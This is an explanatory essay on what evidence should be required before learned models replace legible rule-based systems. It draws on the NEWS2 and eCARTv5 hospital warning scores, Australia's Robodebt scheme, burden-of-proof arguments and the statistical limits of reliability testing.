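# What evidence should be required before learned models replace rule-based systems

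## Rule-based systems, learned models and the burden of proof

A rule-based system makes decisions using written conditions, or a short table of points, that a person can read. Hospitals use such systems to decide which patients need a doctor urgently, banks to decide who gets a loan, control rooms to decide when to sound an alarm, and online platforms to decide which posts to take down. A learned model can do the same jobs using many parameters (adjustable numbers) that a computer program has fitted to records of past cases. Learned models can draw on far more information than a table of points, and they sometimes sort cases more accurately, but they are usually harder for the people in charge of them to follow. An organisation considering replacing a rule-based system with a learned model therefore needs to find out whether the new system performs better and how much its staff will still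 be able to oversee after the change.

The incumbent is the system already in use. It is legible if the people responsible for it can read it, work through it by hand and predict what it will do.

### A warning score worked out by hand

The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which British hospitals use to spot patients who are getting worse, is about as easy to understand as an existing rule-based system can be. The Royal College of Physicians launched it in 2012 because hospitals were using different local scores that could give the same patient different totals (Royal College of Physicians, 2017). NHS England recommends the 2017 revision, NEWS2, according to *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*.

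To calculate a NEWS2 score, a nurse takes six measurements and notes whether the patient is on extra oxygen. Each reading scores points according to the band it falls into. The table below shows the bands and points, with the readings of an invented patient, a 71-year-old woman on her second day in hospital with a chest infection.

| Measurement | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | Her reading | Her points |
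|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer; 25 or more | 22 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation (%) | 96 or more | 94–95 | 92–93 | 91 or less | 94 | 1 |
| Air or extra oxygen | air | – | oxygen | – | air | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less; 220 or more | 108 | 1 |
| Pulse per minute | 51–90 | 41–50; 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less; 131 or more | 104 | 1 |
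| Consciousness | alert | – | – | newly confused, or responds only to voice, only to pain, or not at all | alert | 0 |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0; 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less | 38.4 | 1 |

Her total is 6 out of 20. A total of 0 to 4 calls for a response from the ward's own staff. A 3 on any single row calls for an urgent review, usually by a ward doctor, even if the total is low. A total of 5 or 6 calls for an urgent response from a clinician or team competent in acute illness, and 7 or more calls for an urgent or emergency response from a team with critical-care skills.

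So the patient gets an urgent review. Anyone on the ward can check that result, and no computer is needed to reach it. Staff can just as easily work out what would change it. If her pulse rises from 104 to 111, she scores 7. If a nurse gives her oxygen and her saturation climbs to 96%, she loses one point for saturation and gains two for the oxygen, which also makes 7. A doctor who thinks the total is misleading can point to the row at fault, and the Royal College of Physicians tells staff to escalate when they are more worried than the score suggests.

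This simplicity has drawbacks. Twenty breaths a minute score 0, while twenty-one score 2. The table has no row for age, because its designers doubted that the evidence justified one. A single total doesn't show whether the patient's pulse has been rising or falling overnight, and *Dynamic early warning scores for predicting clinical deterioration* makes the general point that a score simple enough for paper can lose trends and fine detail. An early warning score is an integer that tends to rise with danger, but a score of 6 does not mean a 6% risk, and *Early warning score validation methodologies and performance metrics* warns against treating the score as a direct estimate of risk.

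A scoring table that is easy to read can also be wrong. Too much oxygen is dangerous for some patients with chronic lung disease, who retain carbon dioxide, so their oxygen saturation should be kept at 88–92%. The original National Early Warning Score (NEWS) gave such a patient up to 3 points for a saturation in that range and 2 more for being on oxygen. Doctors reported that this could encourage staff to turn up the oxygen to lower the score. The 2017 revision added a second saturation scale for these patients, on which 88–92% scores 0.

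### The same patient in a learned model

In *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025) describe a learned model for the same job. They built eCARTv5 from 901,491 admissions to Illinois hospitals, and it estimates the risk that a patient will die on the ward or move to intensive care. Its 97 inputs include the vital signs in the table above, as well as the patient's age and body mass index, blood tests, the time of day, nursing records such as the Braden scale (a rating of bedsore risk), and trends. If a blood test is missing, the software uses the last result, but blood gas and lactate results expire after 24 hours.

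The model is built from decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions. In an invented example, the first question is whether the patient's highest breathing rate in the past day was above 24 and, if it was, the second is whether her lowest systolic pressure was below 100. Each route through a tree ends in a number that raises or lowers the estimated risk. The training program uses gradient boosting, which means it grows the trees one after another and fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. To score the patient, the software follows her route through every tree, adds up the numbers, turns the sum into a probability and rescales it to run from 0 to 100. The moderate alarm goes off at 93 and the high-risk alarm at 97.

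Suppose she scores 94. The alarm sounds, much as it did with NEWS, but a doctor who wants to know why the score was 94 and not 92 has no row to point to. Someone could in principle print out every tree and trace her path through each, but nobody will, because there are too many. *Comparison of early warning scores for predicting clinical deterioration and infection* describes an earlier version of eCART, of a related type, as a combination of thousands of trees. Churpek and colleagues list this first among their study's limitations and call for methods that would tell clinicians which variables are driving a patient's risk. Such a post-hoc explanation may be useful, but it is produced afterwards by a separate method and is not the calculation that produced the score.

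The appeal of learned models is their accuracy. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on past records, and eCARTv5 ranked first and NEWS second. Both papers list authors at AgileMD, the company that obtained US clearance to market eCART.

### Degrees of legibility

NEWS and eCARTv5 are two points on a longer scale. At the most legible end is the single written rule, such as "call the emergency team if the pulse goes above 130". Next come point scores like NEWS, which a nurse can add up by hand. After these comes logistic regression, which needs a calculator or a spreadsheet. It gives each input *x* a weight *b* and estimates the probability *p* of the outcome from

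log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

If the right-hand side comes to −2.2, the risk is about 10%. A person can still read the weights and see which inputs raise the risk, though this quickly gets harder as the model becomes more complex. Faisal, Mohammed and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of automated computer-aided risk scores to predict in-hospital mortality*, used logistic regression to combine NEWS2 readings with age, sex, Covid status and, in one version, blood tests. They took logarithms of several readings and used an automated search to add terms for pairs of inputs that act together. Once a model has such terms, nobody can say how a faster pulse changes the risk without knowing the other readings.

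Boosted trees come next, and neural networks are usually at the far end. Neural networks pass the inputs through successive layers of weighted sums, with thousands to billions of weights, and a single weight rarely has a meaning anyone could state.

Whether a model's numbers were learned from data is a separate question from whether the model is illegible, meaning that a person cannot follow it. In *Decision-tree early warning score (DTEWS) validates the design*, Badriyah, Briggs and colleagues used a program to learn a point table from 198,755 sets of vital signs, taken from 35,585 admissions to one hospital. For each vital sign separately, the program looked for the cut-offs that best divided the readings by whether death followed within 24 hours. The average death rate was about 1%. A band with a below-average rate got 0 points, a band with up to twice the average got 1, up to three times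 got 2, and anything higher got 3. The resulting table was almost identical to NEWS and performed almost identically on the same records.

No death had followed any of the readings below 32.1°C, so the formula gave dangerously cold patients a score of 0. The researchers saw this in the table and changed the score to 3. A similar error among the 97 inputs of a boosted model would be much harder to notice.

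Much of NEWS also comes from data. Researchers set the cut-offs for its predecessor, ViEWS, by trial and error, adjusting them to predict death within 24 hours, and the NEWS group then made minor changes. NEWS differs from eCARTv5 mostly in size and form.

Rules can also be hard to understand. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) studies sets of if-then rules that overlap. In its toy example, one rule puts certain blue items weighing more than 80 in class 1, and another puts items weighing less than 85 and larger than 120 in class 0. A blue item of weight 82 and size 130 can satisfy both, and the answer then depends on a tie-break that appears in neither rule. In ordered lists, the first matching rule decides, so explaining why the fortieth rule applied requires accounting for the thirty-nine that did not. Finding a minimal explanation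 is NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast as the list grows. The rule sets that Siala and colleagues tested came from learning software, but their definitions also cover handwritten rules, and a rule book that staff have extended by hand for twenty years could have the same faults. They also point out that every path through a boosted tree is itself a rule, which would make eCARTv5 a rule set too, though one that nobody could read.

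### Measuring how well an alarm works

The most common measure of a warning score is the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen case in which the patient deteriorated has a higher score than a randomly chosen case in which the patient did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the records that Badriyah and colleagues used, NEWS had an AUROC of 0.873 for cardiac arrest, unplanned intensive care or death within 24 hours, and the table that the program learned had 0.877. An AUROC means little unless the predicted outcome is known, because the same score can have very different AUROCs for different outcomes. On the same patients, NEWS had 0.894 for death alone and 0.722 for cardiac arrest alone.

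It also leaves open where to set the alarm, which determines how many alarms staff must answer. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that set off the alarm. A false alarm is one for a patient who was not a case. In *Comparison of Early Warning Scoring Systems for Hospitalized Patients*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2020) applied NEWS to nearly 1.5 million hospital stays in California and Illinois. With the alarm set at a score of 6, sensitivity for death was 87–89%, and 36–37% of all patients set it off. Of every 1,000 Californian patients, about 29 died. The alarm caught 25 or 26 of them, along with roughly 340 patients who survived. Some of those survivors may have lived because staff intervened, so the count of false alarms may overstate the wasted effort.

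Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but misses more patients who deteriorate. Churpek and colleagues assessed every reading, whereas Liu and colleagues used each patient's highest score. Churpek and colleagues counted an alarm as correct if the patient died or was transferred to intensive care within 24 hours. By that stricter count, NEWS had a sensitivity of 49.7% with the alarm at 5, and 5.4% of alarms were correct. With the alarm at 7, sensitivity fell to 28.0% and the share of correct alarms rose to 9.9%. The Royal College of Physicians faced a similar trade-off when it revised NEWS in 2017. The original score treated a 3 on any one row as equal to a total of 5. An analysis of patient records showed that escalating care on a single 3 would increase the workload by 40% but detect only 3% more bad outcomes, so the College downgraded the single 3 as a trigger.

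All these figures describe the patients in the data. Distribution shift is a change between the data used to build a model and the data it receives in use. Faisal and colleagues fitted their model to patients discharged between March and June 2020, before Covid vaccines were available. They stress the date because a vaccinated patient with the same readings a year later may well have faced a different risk.

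External validation, which means testing a model on places or times not used to build it, is a partial check on this. Faisal and colleagues built their model in York and tested it in Scarborough, about 65 kilometres away and under the same management, which is a fairly easy test. eCARTv5 was built in Illinois and tested at 21 hospitals in Florida, Wisconsin, Connecticut and Rhode Island. Many scores have had less external testing. *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients*, a systematic review, counted 40 external validations of NEWS and found eight other scores with none.

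A further step is shadow running, in which the new system runs beside the old one on live data without deciding anything. Churpek and colleagues tested eCARTv5 this way before any study of its effect on care, and compared the live scores for 162,335 hospital stays with scores computed afterwards from the stored records. The live system produced 12% more scores, and its AUROC was 0.817, against 0.825 for the scores computed afterwards. The researchers suggest that the stored records are slightly cleaner than the live data because staff correct and backdate entries. The difference in AUROC was small in this case, but a test on stored records alone would have missed it.

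### Who must show what, and what happens otherwise

None of these measures settles how well a model must perform or who must measure it. Prakken and Sartor's *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof* defines the main kind of legal burden by three elements: which party has to prove a statement, to what degree, and on penalty of losing the issue. The same three questions apply to a learned model: who must supply the evidence (the company selling it, the hospital buying it, or the people who want to keep the rule-based system), how strong the evidence must be, and what happens if no one supplies it.

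Courts require stronger proof for crimes ("beyond reasonable doubt") than for civil claims ("the balance of probabilities"). For a learned model, the evidence required could range from a good AUROC on old records to a live trial that counts deaths. Somebody also has to choose the baseline, the simpler method the model is compared with, and decide how much worse than the baseline the model can be. A hospital might accept a model that misses up to one more deterioration in every hundred than NEWS does, provided it halves the false alarms. If the hospital sets that limit on extra misses in advance, the limit is a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of performance that still counts as "no worse".

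The default is easy to overlook, but it probably decides many cases. In a civil trial with evenly balanced evidence, the party with the burden of proof loses, though nobody has shown that its claim is false. Likewise, a hospital that keeps NEWS because it lacks evidence for a learned model has not found that the model is worse. If the default favours the model instead, the hospital adopts it and keeps it until somebody demonstrates harm.

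The standard of evidence for NEWS was not very demanding when it was introduced. Its designers found the evidence on warning scores "very limited and far from optimal", with no agreed standard for validating one. They could not decide whether to judge a score by deaths, transfers to intensive care or length of stay. They also recognized that a poor result might be due to a slow response rather than the score. Their evidence before launch was a desktop evaluation on past records from one hospital, in which NEWS beat 33 other scores. By their own account, this was probably more testing than any rival had undergone.

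How much evidence to require also depends on whether a hospital replaces a rule-based system such as NEWS with a learned model or uses the two together. *Predicting in-hospital mortality and unanticipated admissions to the intensive care unit* combined NEWS with a learned score based on blood tests, which raised the AUROC from 0.877 to 0.901 at the Portsmouth hospitals and from 0.898 to 0.916 at Oxford. Faisal and colleagues likewise intend their model to support clinical judgement, and clinicians who are concerned about a patient can always override it.

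When a ward adds a learned model to its existing chart, the evidence has to show that the extra information is worth the extra alarms, and if the model fails, staff can still use the chart. Replacing the chart removes that fallback and some of the staff's oversight capacity, meaning their practical ability to check, predict, contest, correct or do without the system. An addition can also become a replacement in practice. A ward that runs both needs a policy for the patient who scores 3 on NEWS and 97 on the model, and if the policy is always to follow the model, NEWS no longer affects decisions.

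## Arguments over who should have to prove what

Researchers disagree about what a hospital should have to show before replacing its chart with a learned model, and about whether to give the chart the benefit of the doubt.

### Rudin's rule

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has proposed a strict rule for high-stakes decisions, such as those in medicine and criminal justice. Under her rule, an organisation should not use a black box, meaning a model whose workings people cannot follow, if an interpretable model is equally accurate.

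1. The people responsible for a high-stakes decision need to see how the model reached its output.
2. A post-hoc explanation does not show them this, because it can misdescribe the model.
3. For many high-stakes problems, a careful team can build an interpretable model that is as accurate as the best black box.
4. An organisation should therefore use a black box only where no interpretable model can match it.

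If interpretable models often match black boxes, Rudin's rule sacrifices little accuracy. She cites a credit-scoring contest as one example of a match. The rule is less strict than it first sounds because it allows a black box when no interpretable model matches it. A hospital could still adopt eCARTv5 if nobody could build an interpretable model that did as well.

The rule is hard to apply because nobody can prove that an equally accurate interpretable model doesn't exist. A team can only report that it searched and didn't find one, and a company selling a black-box model has little reason to search hard. Someone, preferably not the seller, would have to decide how much searching is enough.

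"Equally accurate" also needs a margin. If the black box has an AUROC of 0.82 and the readable model 0.81, the black box is acceptable under a strict reading, even though its advantage could disappear at another hospital. A non-inferiority margin would fix this, but people would then argue about how large it should be.

Rudin's rule also doesn't require a comparison with the system already in use. A newly fitted point table might match a boosted model on past records, and both might still do worse on the ward than the chart the nurses already know. The rule would favour the table over the boosted model, but it wouldn't settle whether the hospital should replace the chart.

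### Simple rules as the baseline

A related argument starts from what usually happens when people compare simple and complex models.

1. On many prediction problems, a short rule is about as accurate as a complex model.
2. A short rule is cheaper to use and easier to check.
3. Anyone who proposes a complex model should therefore show that it beats a good short rule on the task in question.

Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2020), in *Simple rules to guide expert classifications*, tested the claim about accuracy on 21 public data sets, with a recipe they call "select, regress and round". The program first picks a few inputs, adding them one at a time and choosing whichever most improves the fit. It then runs a logistic regression on those inputs alone. Finally it rescales the weights so that the largest has size *M* and rounds each to a whole number:

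points for an input = round(*M* × its weight ÷ the largest weight, ignoring sign)

With *M* = 3, fitted weights of 1.2, 0.7 and −0.3 become 3, 2 and −1, which gives a checklist that a person can add up mentally.

Rules with at most five inputs and points between −3 and 3 had an average AUROC of 0.87, level with logistic regression using every available input (20 on average). Random forests, which in this test combined 1,000 decision trees, reached 0.92. Jung and colleagues consider the gap smaller than one might have expected. But at these scores the rules rank 13 in every 100 pairs of cases the wrong way round, against 8 for random forests, and whether the five extra mistakes matter depends on what the ranking is for.

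The researchers chose only problems that a person could plausibly learn to solve from the listed inputs, and they excluded image recognition. Because they also fitted their short rules to data, the result supports short tables built by statistical methods, but not a table that a committee wrote years ago and nobody has tested since. In a further study of over 100,000 bail cases, they estimated that judges who followed a simple rule could detain a third fewer defendants while increasing the number who appeared in court. They compared the rule with judges' unaided decisions, which required estimating what detained defendants would have done if released.

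Katsikopoulos and Canellas, in *Decoding human behavior with big data?*, report that complex algorithms have been less accurate than rules of thumb at predicting elections, profiling criminals and granting bail. They attribute this partly to social situations being less stable than games such as chess, where AI has done well. They don't dispute the success of deep learning (neural networks with many layers) on images and speech.

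They would accept a complex algorithm for supporting human decisions only if it were as transparent and accurate as simple rules. Hardly any neural network could be that transparent. Read strictly, their standard is closer to a ban than to a burden of proof, because evidence of accuracy alone could not meet it.

Evidence that simple rules are often good enough can't settle a particular case. Edelson and colleagues ranked eCARTv5 above NEWS on hospital records, and an average over 21 other data sets doesn't change that result. But the evidence does justify asking developers to compare a learned model with a simple rule. They have little excuse for not trying Jung and colleagues' method, which needs only free software and gives its answer almost at once.

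### Legitimacy

An accurate enough model could satisfy Rudin's rule or beat a short checklist and still be the wrong way to make a decision. Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan argue this in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning.

1. Decisions about jobs, loans, benefits or liberty exercise power over people, and whoever makes them owes those people a justification.
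2. Part of that justification comes from procedure: the organisation uses relevant information, gives its reasons and lets people challenge the result.
3. Accuracy does not supply these procedures, and a learned model can weaken them.
4. Evidence of accuracy is therefore not enough to justify using the model.

A common reply is that human minds are black boxes too. Barocas and colleagues reject the comparison because employers, lenders and governments rarely leave such decisions to one person. They use formal rules and several layers of staff, which they adopted because individual judgement is hard to inspect. Comparing a learned model with one official's mind therefore leaves out most of what people lose if the model replaces the whole procedure.

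The chapter also separates two meanings of "arbitrary", following the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman. A decision can be arbitrary because the organisation applies its criteria inconsistently, or because the criteria have no good basis, as when a coach always picks a running team by the colour of their shoes. Software easily avoids inconsistency. Accuracy partly addresses the second problem, because a model that predicts well serves the organisation's goal. But accuracy alone gives a rejected applicant no reasons and no way to correct a mistake.

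Katsikopoulos and Canellas describe the case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court sentenced to six years in prison after reading, among other things, a risk score from a program called COMPAS. The company that owned the program kept its workings secret, so Loomis could not examine or challenge the calculation. The state's Supreme Court allowed such scores "if used properly" but did not define proper use. Greater accuracy would not have helped Loomis contest his score. The company chose this secrecy, though, and could just as easily have kept a ten-line point table secret.

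The argument is weaker on a hospital ward, where an alarm that brings a doctor to the bedside takes nothing away from the patient, who mostly needs it to be right. It is strong in a benefits office, where it also applies to handwritten rules. Barocas and colleagues describe software, built without machine learning, for deciding who would get a state-funded carer. Under foot problems, an assessor entered "none" for a person whose foot had been amputated, and the form had no place to record the amputation.

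### The cost of waiting

The opposing case begins with the harm that the incumbent goes on causing while everyone waits for evidence.

1. If the new system is better, each month of delay costs lives or money.
2. Organisations tend to overlook this cost, because a death that a new system causes attracts more blame than one that the old system failed to prevent.
3. The incumbent often entered use on weaker evidence than people now demand of its successor.
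4. A default in favour of the incumbent therefore needs its own justification. Without one it is status quo bias, a preference for an arrangement simply because it is already in place.

One way to check for this bias is to imagine the two systems swapped. Suppose the ward had used eCARTv5 for ten years and somebody proposed going back to a paper chart. If the staff would want strong evidence for that change too, they are probably favouring whatever they already have.

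The charge of a double standard has some truth. The designers of NEWS had tested it on past records from one hospital before its launch, and US bank guidance on checking models excludes rule-based processes. But there are also good reasons to favour an incumbent system. Staff know how to use it, retraining them costs money, and years of use reveal faults, as they did with the oxygen points in NEWS. The last reason holds only if somebody has been looking for faults.

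### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the strongest evidence against giving readable rules an easier test. The government used it from 2015 to 2019 to recover what it believed were welfare overpayments, and its central rule was simple arithmetic. A later public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, described the automation as "a system of business rules" and extremely rigid, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

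Under Australian law, a person's benefit depended on what they earned each fortnight. The tax office held only the total each employer had paid, often for the whole year. The Robodebt rule divided that total evenly across the fortnights in the period. When the average was high enough to reduce the person's benefit, the department treated the difference as a debt.

In a hypothetical example, a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and claims benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights of the year while earning nothing. The full benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 that fortnight. Her employer reported her earnings to the tax office as a single total of $13,000 for the year.

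| Each fortnight on benefit | Her real position | Under the averaging rule |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $0 | $13,000 ÷ 26 = $500 |
| Benefit due | $600 | $600 − 0.5 × ($500 − $100) = $400 |
| Benefit paid | $600 | $600 |
| Overpayment | $0 | $200 |
| Debt over 13 fortnights | $0 | $2,600 |

She reported every dollar correctly and now owes $2,600, plus a 10% penalty. The rule gives the right answer only for people whose pay hardly varies. Many claimants had less steady pay, which government policy had encouraged. Peter Whiteford of the Australian National University noted in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* that the law had changed more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage claimants to take part-time and casual work.

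The Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019) gives the same calculation for a real person, Deanna Amato. She worked at a café and became a full-time student in early 2012. The department divided her year's pay of $24,811 by 366 days and multiplied by 14, which gave $949.05 for every fortnight. It replaced the earnings she had reported with that figure and concluded that she owed $2,924.28. Its letters went to an address she had left in 2014. She learned of the debt in January 2019, after the government took her tax refund.

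When Amato asked about the debt, an officer checked the calculation and corrected a start date, which reduced the debt to $2,504.42, but did not change the averaging. She sued in June 2019. The department then wrote to her employer and bank and had their records within two weeks. She had been overpaid by $1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid by $486.64 across two others.

#### Why nobody stopped it

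In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might conflict with the law, according to the Commission's overview, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). A minute to ministers in February 2015 noted that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal to Cabinet soon afterwards did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same. The government expected the wider package to save $1.7 billion over five years.

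A pilot also produced bad results. Only about 40% of the people contacted in 2015 responded, and the rule applied averaging to those who did not. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* includes the Commission's conclusion that, at full scale, about 60% of planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. Officials went ahead without a proper evaluation. Staff had reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand before Robodebt, but from September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 notices a week.

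The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. Staff had previously asked employers for pay records before deciding that a debt existed. Now recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. If they produced nothing, the debt stood. The notices did not show how the debt was calculated, so even people who suspected a mistake could not find it.

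Several institutions had the chance to stop the scheme. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, examined the business rules and concluded that they reflected the law. Officials had first withheld the 2014 legal advice from him and then supplied it with a false explanation. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly overturned debts calculated by averaging, but the tribunal did not publish those decisions. The department corrected the individual cases and kept averaging. In 2018 outside solicitors drafted advice that averaging was not allowed, and the department never had it finalised.

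In November 2019, as Amato's case was about to settle, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging. The Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and found that officials had acted dishonestly to hide its lack of legal basis. The Commission knew of several people who had died by suicide after receiving alleged debts. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026), the judge who approved the latest settlement, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about $751 million of that. It must now pay up to $548.5 million on top of an earlier settlement of $112 million.

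A burden of proof that applied only to learned models would not have stopped Robodebt, which was rule-based. But Robodebt is weaker evidence of bias towards existing systems, because it was the new system. It replaced a slower process in which staff checked the facts, and anyone who had required good evidence before the change would not have gone past the pilot.

### What legibility contributed

Defenders of readable rules can reply that critics and courts exposed Robodebt because they could read its rules. Australia's main welfare charity body wrote to the minister in December 2016, three months after the full launch, and identified averaging as a source of error. In 2018 a tribunal member relied on a law professor's article about averaging, and that decision prompted the solicitors' advice. The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court* reported that the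 court stated in its orders in Amato's case that the department had "no probative material" for assuming that earnings were even.

In the later class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Murphy (2021) could describe a fault that applied to everyone. A debt was invalid if it depended on averaged tax data alone, with no evidence that the person had earned a steady income. If the department had used a learned model to estimate each overpayment from a hundred inputs, lawyers would have had no single assumption to attack. They would probably have needed error rates from thousands of cases, and the government held the records.

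This is a real advantage, but it did not bring a quick correction. Lawyers recognised the fault in 2014, yet the scheme lasted until 2019. The Ombudsman read the rule and passed it. Officials had access to a legible rule, but the people it affected could barely read it. Much of the early public evidence came from people whose records showed that their debts were wrong, and such records would have exposed a faulty learned model too.

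The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments explain automated decisions in plain language and publish their business rules and algorithms for experts to examine. It also proposed creating a body to audit automated decisions and publishing important tribunal rulings. Parliament of Australia's *Miscalculation* describes another practice based on a readable rule, in which the benefits agency spread people's pay across two or more payment fortnights where the law did not allow it.

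### A burden that varies with the decision

A middle view is that the burden of proof should not always fall on the same side. Evidence takes time and money to collect, so on this view an organisation should match the amount it requires to the risk, requiring more when mistakes would do more harm or would be harder to reverse or detect.

A simple calculation shows why detection matters so much. Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 70% chance that a new model is better than its chart, in which case it would prevent ten deaths a year. There is a 30% chance that it is worse and would cause ten. A two-year trial would settle the question. The expected cost of waiting for the trial is

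0.7 × 10 × 2 = 14 deaths.

If the hospital adopts the model at once, the expected number of deaths from doing so is 0.3 × 10 × the number of years before staff notice the harm and switch back. If they would take six months to notice, that comes to 1.5 deaths, and the hospital should adopt the model now. If they would take five years, it comes to 15, and the trial is slightly better. Staff on a ward could well be slow to notice, because a death after a missed alarm can look like the ordinary course of an illness.

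The main attraction of this reasoning is that it applies to both rules and learned models. By this standard, Robodebt needed strong evidence because it made demands on hundreds of thousands of people, some of the harm was permanent, and unexplained notices made errors hard to find. The weakness is that the people who estimate the stakes and the chance of harm are often the ones who want the change. The officials behind Robodebt had a figure for the savings but no comparable figure for wrongful debts.

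### Which claims studies can settle

Several of these disagreements are about facts, and a study could answer them for a given task.

| Claim | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| A readable model can match the black box | Build both with equal care and compare them on new cases |
| The new system does better than the incumbent in use | Run both in a live trial and count outcomes |
| Delay costs lives or money | Multiply the benefit measured in a trial by the length of the delay |
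| The incumbent never met the standard now demanded | Examine the evidence from before its launch |
| People find faults sooner in a readable system | Plant known faults in both kinds of system and time how long people take to find them |

Other premises are about values. A trial can measure how many more deteriorating patients a model catches, but it can't determine how many of those additional cases a hospital should accept missing to keep a chart that its nurses can read. A study also can't show whether someone who is refused a benefit deserves reasons even when giving them would not change the decision.

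## How much testing statistical theory says is needed

The number of cases a test needs depends on what the tester wants to show. Nobody can run enough tests to show that a system will fail less than once in a billion hours. Showing that a new warning score catches about as many patients as NEWS requires a very large but feasible trial.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system handles *n* independent cases without failing. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. For small *p*, solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

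*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations with no deaths. A surgeon who has had no serious accident in 300 operations can be 95% confident only that the risk per operation is below 1 in 100.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same reasoning to tests of whether a chatbot gives harmful answers. If none of 520 test prompts produces one, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. A model that gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000 would give none in a 313-prompt test 73% of the time.

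When a test finds failures, the tester should still compare the upper bound on the failure rate, not the estimated rate, with the limit. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) gives an invented example of a customer-support system with an estimated serious-failure rate of 1.8%, an upper bound of 2.9% and a limit of 2.5%. The evidence does not support accepting the system because the upper bound is above the limit.

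The rule also applies to hours of operation. To support a claim of at most one failure per million hours, a tester needs about three million hours without a failure, which is about 340 years for one unit. An existing system may already have run that long. For example, an alarm used in 1,000 control rooms for 20 years has accumulated about 175 million hours, although this helps only if somebody would have recorded its failures. A new system has no such record, whether it is a learned model or a set of handwritten rules.

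The rule also shows how little evidence supported the score of 0 that Badriyah and colleagues' program gave dangerously cold patients. If there had been 30 readings that low, none followed by a death, the true death rate could still have been as high as 10%, or ten times the average.

### Why testing cannot show extreme reliability

Aviation authorities have long required that some aircraft systems cause catastrophic failures less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that this is not unreasonable. Even at that rate, one such system would have about a 10% chance of causing at least one catastrophic failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

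They then ask what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after watching a program run for *t*₀ hours without failing. Under their assumptions, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

After a program runs for 1,000 hours without failing, it has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. An observer who wants even odds that it will last another billion hours must first watch it run for a billion without failing, or start with strong reasons to trust it.

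Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA. They calculated that if a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, testing one unit would take an average of 1,141,550 years to produce the first failure. Testing 10,000 units at once would still take an average of 114 years.

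Fixing faults during testing does not help enough, because testers tend to find the frequent faults first. In test data from a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, nearly twelve times as much testing raised the estimated mean time to failure less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out by testing requires another long run of the program.

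Engineers have also tried running several separately written programs and taking a majority vote. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can confirm that the failures are independent without testing for just as long. They cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. A ward that keeps NEWS as a backup for a learned model faces the same problem, since both may miss the same unusual patients.

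Systems that decide rarely and that testers can run quickly are an exception. If a program makes one decision a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli put the expected test time at 1.32 years. For warning scores and loan decisions, a computer can replay thousands of old cases in seconds, but the tester also needs the right answer for each case, and no hospital has records of a billion patients. Simulation can supply the cases, as it does for aircraft encounters. Looking back on their argument, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, but say the main doubt then becomes whether the simulator and the program that marks the answers can be trusted. They also say they did not set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system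 and the budget.

### What reading the design adds

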